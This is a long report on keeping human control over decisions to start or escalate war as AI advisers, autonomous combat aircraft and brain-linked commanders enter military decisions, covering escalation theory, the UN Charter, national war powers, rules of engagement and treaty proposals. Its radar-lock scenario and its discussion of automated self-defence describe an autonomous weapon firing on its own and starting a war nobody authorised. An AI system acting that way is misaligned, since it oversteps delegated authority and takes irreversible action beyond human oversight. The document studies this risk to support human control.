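# Human control over decisions to start or escalate war when AI and augmented commanders take part

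## Who decides on war, and how machines enter the decision

Human control over decisions on war concerns who may start or escalate an armed conflict, and who does so in practice, when artificial intelligence (AI) takes part. The subject draws on international law, how armed forces organise command, and the study of how crises grow into wars. Political leaders have traditionally made the decision to fight, relying on officers, diplomats and intelligence agencies for information about the enemy. Software now produces part of that information. Air forces are also developing combat aircraft that fly without a pilot, and some proposals would connect a commander's brain to a machine.

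Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that scholars and governments have concentrated on machines that pick their own targets and software that recommends targets, while neglecting the earlier decision on whether to go to war. They cite the Political Declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023, which treats military AI as weapons systems and refers only to the law on how wars are fought. They think this neglect arises because software that advises a cabinet does not look like part of the chain of steps that ends in a killing. Such software also often has harmless civilian uses, and governments discuss war in secret and dislike outside limits on how they do it.

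Erskine and Miller see the beginnings of a change. In 2024, 61 states backed a document from a summit in Seoul that mentions escalation and the UN Charter. But the main negotiation, the expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, still concerns how the laws of war apply to a weapon once someone has switched it on. In November 2026, states meeting there extended the talks through 2027 and 2028, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

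### Four levels of decision

Several decisions separate a government's choice to go to war from the launch of a missile, and different people make them. Four levels are enough to distinguish these decisions.

The highest of four levels of decision is the resort to force, a state's decision to use armed force against another state. Political leaders normally make this decision, under rules that come chiefly from the UN Charter. The second level is escalation within a crisis or war, such as bombing a new kind of target, bringing in a new weapon or carrying the fighting into another country. Political leaders usually decide on the large steps and let senior commanders take smaller ones within limits. The third level is the order for an attack, in which a commander sends particular forces against a particular target. The lowest level is the single engagement, in which a pilot, a gun crew or a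 weapon fires or holds fire. Rules of engagement, a military's standing orders on when its forces may shoot, govern much of what happens at this level.

*The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, draws this structure as an iceberg. The political decision is at the bottom. Above it, strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those into tasks, and tactical command directs the units that fight the enemy. The tip is the firing of the weapon. In this picture, people have already decided a great deal before any weapon, autonomous or not, is used.

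The infographic leaves out self-defence and sudden contact between opposing forces. In those cases, someone low in the chain of command may act first, and leaders then have to choose a response to something they never ordered. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, collects several examples. Nobody knows who fired the first shot at Lexington in 1775, but neither commander had ordered it, and the fighting that followed lasted more than six years. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against a North Vietnamese boat attack that was not happening. The United States responded with air strikes, and within days Congress authorised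 President Johnson to use force in Vietnam.

Lin-Greenberg (2024), however, argues in *Wars are not accidents* that wars very rarely start by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and US leaders chose not to retaliate. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and no war between the United States and Iran followed. According to the RAND study, even the shot at Lexington began the war without causing it. So a low-level act can force leaders to make a choice, but it seldom determines what they choose, at least when they have time to think.

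### Escalation, its ladder and its thresholds

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any increase in violence. Under this definition, a single bomb on a capital city will probably count as escalation, while a heavier bombardment of the same trenches may not.

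On this account, the thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation. The planners had unknowingly made a decision that belonged at a higher level. Better intelligence often would not have helped, because leaders may not know how they will react to an event until it happens. This makes it hard to write the thresholds down in advance, whether for a junior officer or for a machine.

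The usual image for escalation is a ladder, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn worked out most fully in his book *On Escalation*. The Harvard Crimson's 1965 review described forty-four rungs and six thresholds, running from an "ostensible crisis" to a "spasm war" in which a nation fires everything it has. According to Prospect magazine, the lowest three rungs consist of moves such as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn considered the line between using and not using them the clearest limit available once a war has begun. In a passage reprinted in a Hudson Institute collection of his writings, he calls the ladder a convenient list of options and says that no path up it is inevitable.

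*Dangerous Thresholds* criticizes the image of escalation as a ladder. Real conflicts can grow in several directions at once, and no one can say for certain whether the first conventional bombing of a city ranks above or below the first gas attack on troops. The study also objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, but states can escalate without meaning to, and they usually find de-escalating harder than escalating. The study instead compares escalation to people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

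It then separates three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it thinks the step is worthwhile, as Germany did when it introduced poison gas in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. China entered the Korean War in 1950 after UN forces advanced into North Korea, a possibility American leaders had dismissed. Accidental escalation starts with something leaders never intended, such as the bombs on London. The remedies differ and can conflict. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they don't stop the other side from crossing a threshold it cannot see, and forces kept on high alert as a deterrent are more likely to have accidents.

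### Adviser, fighter, augmented commander

Machines can enter these decisions by three routes. Erskine and Miller describe two, and the third, the augmented commander, is an addition to their scheme.

The first way machines enter the decision is as advisers. A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. It might estimate whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or an invasion, or rank possible replies. Some of these systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and produces text, including analysis and recommendations. Erskine and Miller call a direct role for AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", as they had already forecast in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*. They argue this because AI has spread through other fields of decision, states fear falling behind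 their rivals, and technology companies now sell to the military. They also concede that the claim remains speculative, which is hard to reconcile with "inevitable". Their evidence so far is limited to reported tests of software that predicts an adversary's attacks, and the use of AI in intelligence work, which reaches leaders indirectly.

A machine can also take part as a fighter. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. An autonomous fighter is such a system built as a combatant platform, which in this report mainly means an uncrewed combat aircraft. Erskine and Miller are concerned about automated self-defence. Two autonomous aircraft or submarines from rival states might meet and react to each other, or a system might respond to a cyberattack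 by itself, and the exchange could amount to the start of a war. The machine's owners would in effect have delegated the decision to go to war, even though nobody had asked the machine to make it.

The remaining way for machines to enter the decision is through augmentation of the commander. An augmented commander, popularly called a cyborg commander, is a person whose perception or judgement is joined to a machine, for instance by a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into computer commands. A decision-support system shows its advice on a screen, so the commander can at least see that it is advice. Augmentation may make it hard for observers, and perhaps for the commander, to distinguish the machine's advice from the commander's own judgement.

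### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control over weapons usually borrow terms from engineering. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a weapon as having a human in the loop if it can use force only on a human command, and a human on the loop if a person oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects targets and uses force with no human input. Human Rights Watch also puts a weapon in this last category if it nominally has a human on the loop but the supervision is very weak.

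Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process one has in mind. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of a car on adaptive cruise control. The driver, who steers and switches the system on, is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead, since the driver only watches the system do that. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds the same ambiguity in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, compared the pilot in the crewed aircraft to someone calling plays for a team. Some would put that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of it. The label may change again if the uncrewed aircraft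 leaves its task to meet a sudden threat to the pilot.

DiNapoli would drop the "in the loop" vocabulary, partly because it sets no standard for how good the human involvement must be. The words are too common to avoid, but they are safe only when the writer specifies the level of decision. For example, a president can be in the loop on the resort to force even if nobody is in the loop on a single engagement that may start the war.

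### Authority, influence and cause

Having authority over a decision means having the right to make it, so that subordinates must obey and the state is responsible for the result. Influencing a decision means changing what the person with authority believes or chooses. Causing an outcome requires neither authority nor influence. The German crews who bombed London by mistake in August 1940 had no authority to start a campaign against cities and were not advising anyone to start one, but their bombing helped cause one.

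Human organisations already separate the authority to start a war from knowledge of what the order will do and control over it. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, had the authority and wanted to keep Britain out of the war. The army's mobilisation plan required an advance into Belgium, which Britain had promised by treaty to defend, and according to *Dangerous Thresholds* only the army could have told him so. He gave the order, but the officers who had written the plan had already determined much of what it would lead to.

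AI can widen each of these gaps. Erskine and Miller write that, where AI only advises, people remain the "final arbiters" of whether to use force. That is correct about who has authority, but it leaves open how far the advice shaped the choice. They also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In their account, AI could affect nuclear decisions in three ways. First, it could receive discretion over nuclear use, which governments have widely rejected. Second, it could supply information to the leader who decides, which Erskine and Miller expect to happen more and more. Third, it could alter the balance between nuclear forces, and so the pressures on every leader, without advising anybody. A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch decision addresses only the first.

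### A fighter, a radar lock and a few seconds

Encounters between military aircraft over contested seas can leave little time to decide. Japan's Ministry of Defense reported in *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) that Chinese J-15 fighters from the carrier *Liaoning* directed their radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa twice on 6 December 2025, intermittently for about three minutes in the afternoon and about half an hour in the evening. Japan protested and reported no damage. A Chinese navy spokesperson rejected the Japanese account and accused Japan's aircraft of harassing a training exercise.

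A radar lock traditionally means that a fighter's radar has stopped scanning the sky and fixed on one aircraft, the last step before it can guide a missile. Older radars gave the targeted pilot an unmistakable warning. Newer ones can steer several narrow beams at once and guide a missile while still appearing to search, according to The Aviationist's *Chinese J-15s ‘Lock On’ JASDF F-15s Near Okinawa* (2025). In the extreme case, the first clear sign of an attack is the missile's own seeker switching on, seconds before impact. The article classes a lock as hostile intent, meaning preparation to use force, rather than a hostile act, in which force is already in use or unmistakably about to be. Hard manoeuvring at close range can make the two hard to tell apart. Vaid (2025) notes in *Japan says China military jet locked radar on its aircraft* that fighters also use radar simply to search, although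 a Japanese official replied that nobody needs to use radar intermittently for that purpose.

Such meetings continue, including two in 2026 between crewed aircraft. In September, according to a Philippine military spokesman cited in *Chinese J-16 dangerously intercepts PH patrol aircraft over Bajo de Masinloc* (2026), a Chinese fighter trained its targeting crosshairs on a Philippine aircraft near a disputed shoal. On 3 October, a Chinese J-16 repeatedly flew very close to a Philippine patrol plane in the same area.

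Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same stretch of sea and are not at war. State A keeps an uncrewed autonomous fighter on patrol there. The aircraft is technically able to select and attack a target by itself, though how far its orders allow this can vary. A crewed fighter from state B approaches and locks its radar on the aircraft. The lock may be a warning, or it may come just before a missile, and A's commander cannot tell which from the sensor data. The commander is following the encounter over a data link from a headquarters on land, where a decision-support system displays an estimate of the other pilot's intentions and a recommended response. The commander has a few seconds to choose whether to order the aircraft to fire, order it to turn away, or wait. A's political leaders do not yet know about the encounter.

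## What the law says about who may decide

The commander watching that radar lock acts under several bodies of law. The UN Charter limits when a state may use force. National law determines who may commit the state to using force and how far down the chain of command they may delegate that power. Once shooting starts, international humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the two sides fight. None of these expressly requires a human to make the decision to go to war. The closest provision is a phrase about attacks in a 1977 treaty, and lawyers disagree about what it requires.

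### The Charter binds the state

The law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, rests chiefly on two articles of the UN Charter. Article 2(4) requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against each other. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that uses this right must report to the Security Council. The Council can also authorise force, and a government can invite foreign troops, but neither exception applies to a sudden encounter between two aircraft.

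Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, adds two conditions. Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful option would do, and proportionate, meaning no greater than it takes to defeat the attack or threat. States have long disagreed about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. The usual test for imminence goes back to 1837, when British troops burned the steamer *Caroline* on the American side of the Niagara River because it had carried Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many states accept anticipatory self-defence within those limits, and some would go further. Webster's test is troubling when machines are involved, because a state's claim to strike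 first is strongest when people have no time to think, and those conditions also favour leaving the decision to a machine.

The Charter's rules apply to states and do not specify which official or device must judge that an attack is coming. If a state's armed forces shoot, the state is responsible, whether the order came from a president, a lieutenant or a computer. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI pushes the law further in this direction, because it may be impossible to establish what a state intended when an opaque system acted for it, so lawyers will have to look at the effects.

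The law on mistakes is less clear. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state that uses force because it wrongly believes it is under attack has broken the Charter, however careful it was. But after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States suggested that an honest mistake might not be unlawful, and several other governments seemed to agree. Ashley Deeks, an American international lawyer, argues in a brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* that an error by an AI system will probably count as a wrongful act unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. Software is neither honest nor dishonest, so a court would presumably have to examine how carefully people trained, tested and deployed it.

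### Can software apply the tests for self-defence?

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) assumed that governments would inevitably use machine learning when deciding whether to use force, and asked how the law would apply. They imagined a system that estimates how likely a neighbour's preparations are to end in an attack, and weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of waiting too long. Another system might predict whether means short of force would work, or identify the one command centre whose loss would stop the attack. They thought such systems could improve on current practice, because they doubted that political and military leaders do the detailed risk analysis that is routine in health care.

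Their doubts are about the data. Machine learning finds correlations in past cases, but states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in widely differing circumstances. States also bluff, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s. Language models, which came later, can give an estimate without a dataset of past attacks, but checking those estimates still requires past cases, and there are hardly more of those than in 2018.

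Someone also has to turn "necessary" and "proportionate" into code, but governments disagree about what the words mean. A state with a permissive view of self-defence would train its system on different examples than a cautious state would. An enemy who knew about an automated defence might route an attack through a third country's networks, so that the response hit that country and drew it into a war.

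Deeks and colleagues consider it science fiction, for now, that a computer would make the final decision to take a nation to war. They worry more about a gradual loss of control, in which one system's small error feeds into the next and the leader finally chooses among options that software has already shaped.

They make an exception for cyber defence, where an attack may move too fast for anyone to approve the response. To keep two automated defences from starting a war, they propose that the machine should alert a person and do no more than is needed to halt the attack. Political and military leaders would have to approve any wider counter-offensive. They also suggest that a state could perhaps lawfully deploy a system whose next step it can't predict, if it had good reason to trust that every step available to the system was lawful. The system would then be reliable in a legal sense, but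 the government would struggle to explain afterwards why it had used force.

### National law chooses the decider

The Charter leaves each state to choose who commits it to war, and the United States, Britain and Germany have chosen differently.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone* (Deeks and Anderson, 2019) describes two tests that executive branch lawyers use to decide whether the president may use force without Congress. They first ask whether the president could reasonably find that military action serves important national interests, which include protecting government property. They then ask whether the expected "nature, scope and duration" of the fighting would make it a war that needs Congress's approval. The risk of escalation matters to the second test, but the lawyers tend to defer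 to policymakers on how large it is. Many critics say this approach gives Congress too small a role. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them within 60 days, extendable to 90, unless Congress authorises them to stay longer.

Executive-branch lawyers have taken "hostilities" to mean that US units are actively exchanging fire with enemy units. That definition is hard to apply to uncrewed forces. In late 2025 the Trump administration argued that its strikes on suspected drug boats were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. On this view, Congress has less say as machines do more of the fighting.

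In Britain, ministers commit the armed forces under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch, and no statute obliges them to ask Parliament. Since the vote on Iraq in 2003, the House of Commons has been expected to debate military action before it begins, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the government dropped its plan to strike Syria after the Commons voted against it, but in April 2018 Theresa May joined strikes on Syria without a vote.

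Germany is much stricter. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed deployments abroad need the approval of the Bundestag, normally in advance. A 2005 statute requires the government's request to state the mission, area, maximum number of soldiers and duration. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must end the operation if the Bundestag then refuses consent. Under the statute, a deployment occurs when soldiers are taking part in armed operations or can expect to. It is not obvious how that definition applies to an aircraft with no soldier aboard and perhaps none steering it.

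None of these arrangements governs decisions made in the few seconds of a radar lock. A German mandate comes closest because it can limit the aircraft's mission in advance. In *Delegating war initiation to machines*, Deeks (2024) shares Erskine and Miller's concern about automated self-defence, which states may come to consider necessary against hypersonic missiles. Domestic law determines whether a leader may delegate the decision to start a war, but none of the three constitutions has an express rule on this. In a brief for Erskine, Deeks urges senior leaders to issue clear instructions on such delegation before they are needed.

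### How a unit gets permission to shoot

In practice, states delegate the power to escalate mainly through rules of engagement. According to the US military lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, the purposes of these rules include controlling the transition from peacetime to combat and making commanders' actions reflect national policy when they cannot reach their superiors.

The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy of the 2005 US Standing Rules of Engagement under the Freedom of Information Act. Under these rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people or property, including force used directly to impede the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent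 force of these kinds. Someone at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

Even a junior officer in charge of a patrol may open fire on another state's forces to protect the patrol, whereas only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise the defence of an ally's ship. If time permits, a unit defending itself should warn the other side and let it withdraw. Its response may be more intense than the provocation, but the nature, duration and scope of the response should not exceed what the defence requires.

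Gaston (2017) found, in a study of hostile intent, that most European countries give their soldiers less freedom to respond to ambiguous threats, because they base self-defence on domestic law and read it narrowly. Allies flying together may therefore be allowed different responses to the same radar lock. The US Air Force has yet to settle how an autonomous system would work in a coalition with several sets of rules, a research question it posed in Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*.

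Lawyers also disagree about where a unit's right to defend itself comes from. Yoram Dinstein, an authority on the law of war, treats a single unit's reply to an attack as national self-defence on a small scale, so that Article 51 applies to it. Trumbull (2012), in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, argues that unit self-defence is a separate right under customary law. States do not act as though they must report every such exchange to the Security Council, and international criminal law recognises a person's right to self-defence alongside the state's.

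### Does an uncrewed aircraft have anything to defend?

Trumbull was writing about soldiers, but the dispute also affects uncrewed aircraft. If the right of self-defense comes from a soldier's entitlement to stay alive, an uncrewed aircraft has no such right, but if the right belongs to the state, the state can defend the aircraft as it would any other part of its forces.

Lin (2016) raised almost this problem in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*. When a fire-control radar lights up a crewed American aircraft, the crew may have the right to destroy the radar, and Lin asked whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. Lin had no view on the answer but expected that the rules would have to be reinterpreted or rewritten. *The Problematic Nexus*, an Air University study of uncrewed combat aircraft, has a section headed "No Inherent Right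 to Self-Defense". The wording of the US rules suggests otherwise, since it covers designated property and interference with a mission as well as danger to people. The US Navy also classes its uncrewed aircraft as military aircraft, according to *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (Reynolds and Nasu, 2025).

The best-known test came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Persian Gulf. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, which the United States denied. According to Deeks and Anderson, if Iran was right, it could probably shoot lawfully, at least after a warning. If the drone was in international airspace, Iran broke the law, but that did not necessarily entitle the United States to strike back. A state may use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", a term the International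 Court of Justice reserved for the gravest uses of force in its 1986 judgment in a case brought by Nicaragua. The United States rejects that threshold. Even so, Deeks and Anderson thought an American claim of self-defence was weaker because the shooting could not have caused casualties, and they knew of no precedent for such a claim.

The two governments' conduct did little to settle the law. Iran told the UN that it had acted under Article 51, according to Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force*, although a state policing its own airspace may not need to invoke self-defence. The United States planned strikes with cruise missiles and crewed aircraft but called them off, according to Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder on Aborted U.S. Strike and Cyber Operation Against Iran*. President Trump said it would have made a "big, big difference" if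 the drone had carried a person.

The states most likely to confront each other over disputed seas also disagree about how serious a use of force must be to count as an armed attack. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an article from a Chinese research group, objects that the US Navy's legal handbook makes self-defence too easy to invoke by rejecting the Court's test. Older agreements may not cover uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and struck it. Those manoeuvres would have violated a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024).

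The law probably allows a state to use some force to protect an uncrewed aircraft, but the state will struggle to show that killing a pilot was necessary to do so.

### The targeting rules and their missing subject

IHL contains more about those who decide. Its main modern text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as custom. Forces must distinguish military targets from civilians and attack only the targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and they must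 refrain from attacks that would break the proportionality rule.

These words can be read as requiring a human decider. "Those who" refers to people, and their duties require judgement about a particular attack. A commander may have to weigh the military value of destroying a bridge against the harm to families living beside it, and can hardly do so without knowing what the weapon will strike. On this reading, when a weapon selects the target itself, nobody has decided upon that attack in the sense the article requires.

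The other reading is that the drafters assumed a human because in 1977 there was no alternative. The article places duties on whoever plans and decides on an attack. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for a defined time has planned an attack, and must take the precautions at that point. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* likewise places the duties on persons rather than on the weapon. The next paragraph of Article 57 supports this reading a little, because it requires an attack on the wrong target to be cancelled or suspended without specifying who must do so, which means a machine might fulfil the duty. Opponents can fairly reply that the duty arises when the error "becomes apparent", which raises the question of who must notice it.

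Both readings involve a person at some point, but they differ on how much a single "attack" can include. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which could mean one missile or a whole day's patrol. A person has to decide on each missile under the narrower meaning, while one decision in the morning may be enough if the whole patrol counts as an attack. The text doesn't settle this, and the assumption reading seems to describe better what the drafters wrote. Deeks and colleagues conclude that whether a machine may have the final say in killing is a matter of "policy and ethics rather than law", which is one reason states are still negotiating over it in Geneva.

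The phrase may matter less for a fight over open water than the debate implies. Article 57 has a separate paragraph for operations at sea or in the air, which places the duty on "each Party to the conflict", meaning the state.

Article 36 adds a safeguard before a weapon reaches the field. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether the Protocol or other international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Australia recommitted itself to such reviews for military AI in March 2026, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. A review can reveal that a weapon confuses airliners with bombers. But reviewers usually concentrate on the law of weapons and targeting, so they might approve a weapon that is likely to start a war by hitting the military aircraft it was designed to hit.

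### Why a lawful attack can widen a war

IHL deliberately applies equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting. If the aggressor's soldiers had fewer rights, each side would call the other the aggressor and deny those rights to the prisoners it held. The drawback is that an attack's legality under IHL does not depend on whether it escalates the war.

Suppose a state bombs a remote radar station that gives its enemy warning of nuclear missiles. The station is a military target and no civilians live nearby, so the rules of distinction and proportionality do not prohibit the attack. The enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is next, but proportionality under international humanitarian law (IHL) weighs civilian harm against military advantage and does not count the danger of provoking the enemy. Serbian leaders saw NATO's use of cruise missiles in 1995 as a major escalation, but this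 made no legal difference either.

The Charter imposes some restraint, because proportionality in *jus ad bellum* compares the overall harm with the aims of the defence. A state repelling a border raid can't lawfully destroy the raider's capital. But if the aim requires a wider war, this rule allows one. It also applies to the state's campaign as a whole, so it gives little guidance to an officer deciding whether to strike a single target.

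### The radar lock under each body of law

We first assume that the encounter over the disputed sea takes place in international airspace. State A's autonomous fighter detects the lock, fires on its own and kills state B's pilot.

Under the Charter, A has used force and needs Article 51 to justify it. It must show that an attack was imminent, and a lock that may have been a warning is weak evidence. It must also explain why its aircraft could not turn away, when waiting risked, at worst, the loss of a machine. If A's engineers set the aircraft to fire at any lock, a plea of reasonable mistake is unlikely to succeed. B has lost a pilot, so its claim to have suffered an armed attack is stronger than A's.

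If the commander gives the order, the legal test is the same, but A might find it easier or harder to pass. The commander may know that last month's locks came to nothing, or that B's pilot has just answered a radio call, and has to take this into account. The decision-support system's estimate is one more fact to consider, and a high probability given without reasons would be a poor defence before the Security Council.

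The analysis could change if the aircraft were over waters that A considers its own, because A would then claim a right to police its airspace. Opinio Juris' *The Global Hawk Incident* (2019) says it "depends" whether such an incident falls under the Charter's rules on force or under the ordinary law of airspace. But states expect a warning before anyone shoots at a crewed military aircraft in peacetime. Since B claims the same waters, it would see A's aircraft as the intruder.

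Under national law, the commander's order is easier to assess than a machine firing alone. All three constitutions leave room for a unit to respond to an immediate threat, and debate in Congress or Parliament would follow. When the machine fires alone, lawyers have to identify who deployed it with permission to fire and ask whether that person had the power to give that permission.

American-style rules of engagement would let the commander treat the lock as hostile intent, subject to a warning if time allows. They suit the machine poorly because they give the right of self-defence to "unit commanders" and "military members", and the aircraft is neither. A person would therefore have to judge in advance which signals show hostile intent. But the rules also include the caution that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", and an instruction to fire when locked relies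 on a single action. The released copy begins to give examples but breaks off at "missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when".

IHL would be the easiest body of law for A to comply with. It applies even to the missile that starts the conflict, on the widely held view that any armed force between two states begins an armed conflict. B's fighter is a military target and its pilot a combatant. With no airliner or fishing boat in the way, the shot satisfies distinction and proportionality whether the commander ordered it or the aircraft fired on its own, unless one accepts the stricter reading of Article 57. A could therefore comply with the law of targeting while starting a war in breach of the Charter. It is a separate question whether any individual would be tried for that, either as a negligent superior or for the crime of aggression.

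## The case for human control over every attack

Many governments and humanitarian organisations want a treaty that would require human control, whether or not the law of targeting already requires a person to choose each target. By August 2026, 130 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that includes Human Rights Watch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law, also wants a treaty.

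The ICRC asks for humans to control the effects of every attack, but not for a person to approve each shot. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records its delegate saying in the final week of the Geneva expert talks that IHL requires "humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon itself. An officer could therefore send out a weapon that finds its own target, provided the officer can foresee and limit what it will do in that attack.

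The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately foresee, as well as those that target people, and would restrict all others. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing these others only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Such objects remain military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers may be a lawful target for an hour but could be full of commuters again by the time the weapon arrives. In a separate legal paper, the ICRC (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in roughly this way, usually with no civilians nearby and often with a person supervising. It worries that they are loosening those limits.

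Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also want to ban weapons that target people, but Stop Killer Robots puts more weight on morality. It warned in August 2026 that negotiators were so focused on compliance with existing law that they risked playing down the wider importance of human control.

### Dignity, unpredictability, law and escalation

The argument from dignity concerns the person the weapon kills. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines, which have neither morality nor a life to lose, should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, someone killed because a sensor reading matched a profile is wronged beyond the death itself, because nobody considered whether that person should die.

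This argument does not depend on the machine's accuracy, so better engineering would not refute it. But it also counts against some older weapons. A gunner who shells a map reference twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people there either, and supporters of human control are not trying to ban artillery. They can reply that the gunner at least decided to kill whoever was at that spot, though an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into an area could say much the same. The argument is more convincing against weapons that seek out individual people.

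Supporters also worry that users will not know what a weapon will do once they activate it. Ireland's delegate pointed out in Geneva that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, according to another United Nations transcript. An officer may check a stretch of sea at nine in the morning, and a ferry may be crossing it by noon. AI can make this worse if nobody can explain why it classified an object as it did. But some weapons are more predictable than others, and armed forces can reduce the problem with testing, short missions and small areas. The concern therefore supports strict limits on many weapons and a ban only on the least predictable.

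Norway's delegate argued that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and then be able to make the weapon act on their conclusion. Norway objected to a draft sentence that seemed to let a commander settle the legal question before switching the weapon on, because Article 57's duty of constant care can require a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who has checked every setting has taken care, but does not control the weapon if nobody can recall it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control".

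The argument from escalation bears most directly on decisions about war, but supporters have developed it less than their other arguments. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that leaders would find it easier to go to war if machines replaced their troops, because fewer of their own people would die. The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons also listed conflict escalation among the dangers. Erskine and Miller's worry about machines that react to each other is also about escalation. Bangladesh's delegate appealed to self-interest, saying that states give up weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them.

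The humanitarian arguments apply only weakly to the radar lock. State B's fighter is military by nature, and there may be no civilians to protect over open water. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that have a target profile representing people. A profile of a fighter aircraft probably falls outside the ban, even with a pilot inside the aircraft. An autonomous shot at B's fighter is therefore close to the use the ICRC considers least risky, so the case for a human decision rests mostly on the risk of escalation.

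### From a slogan to tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what that meant. It wanted a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

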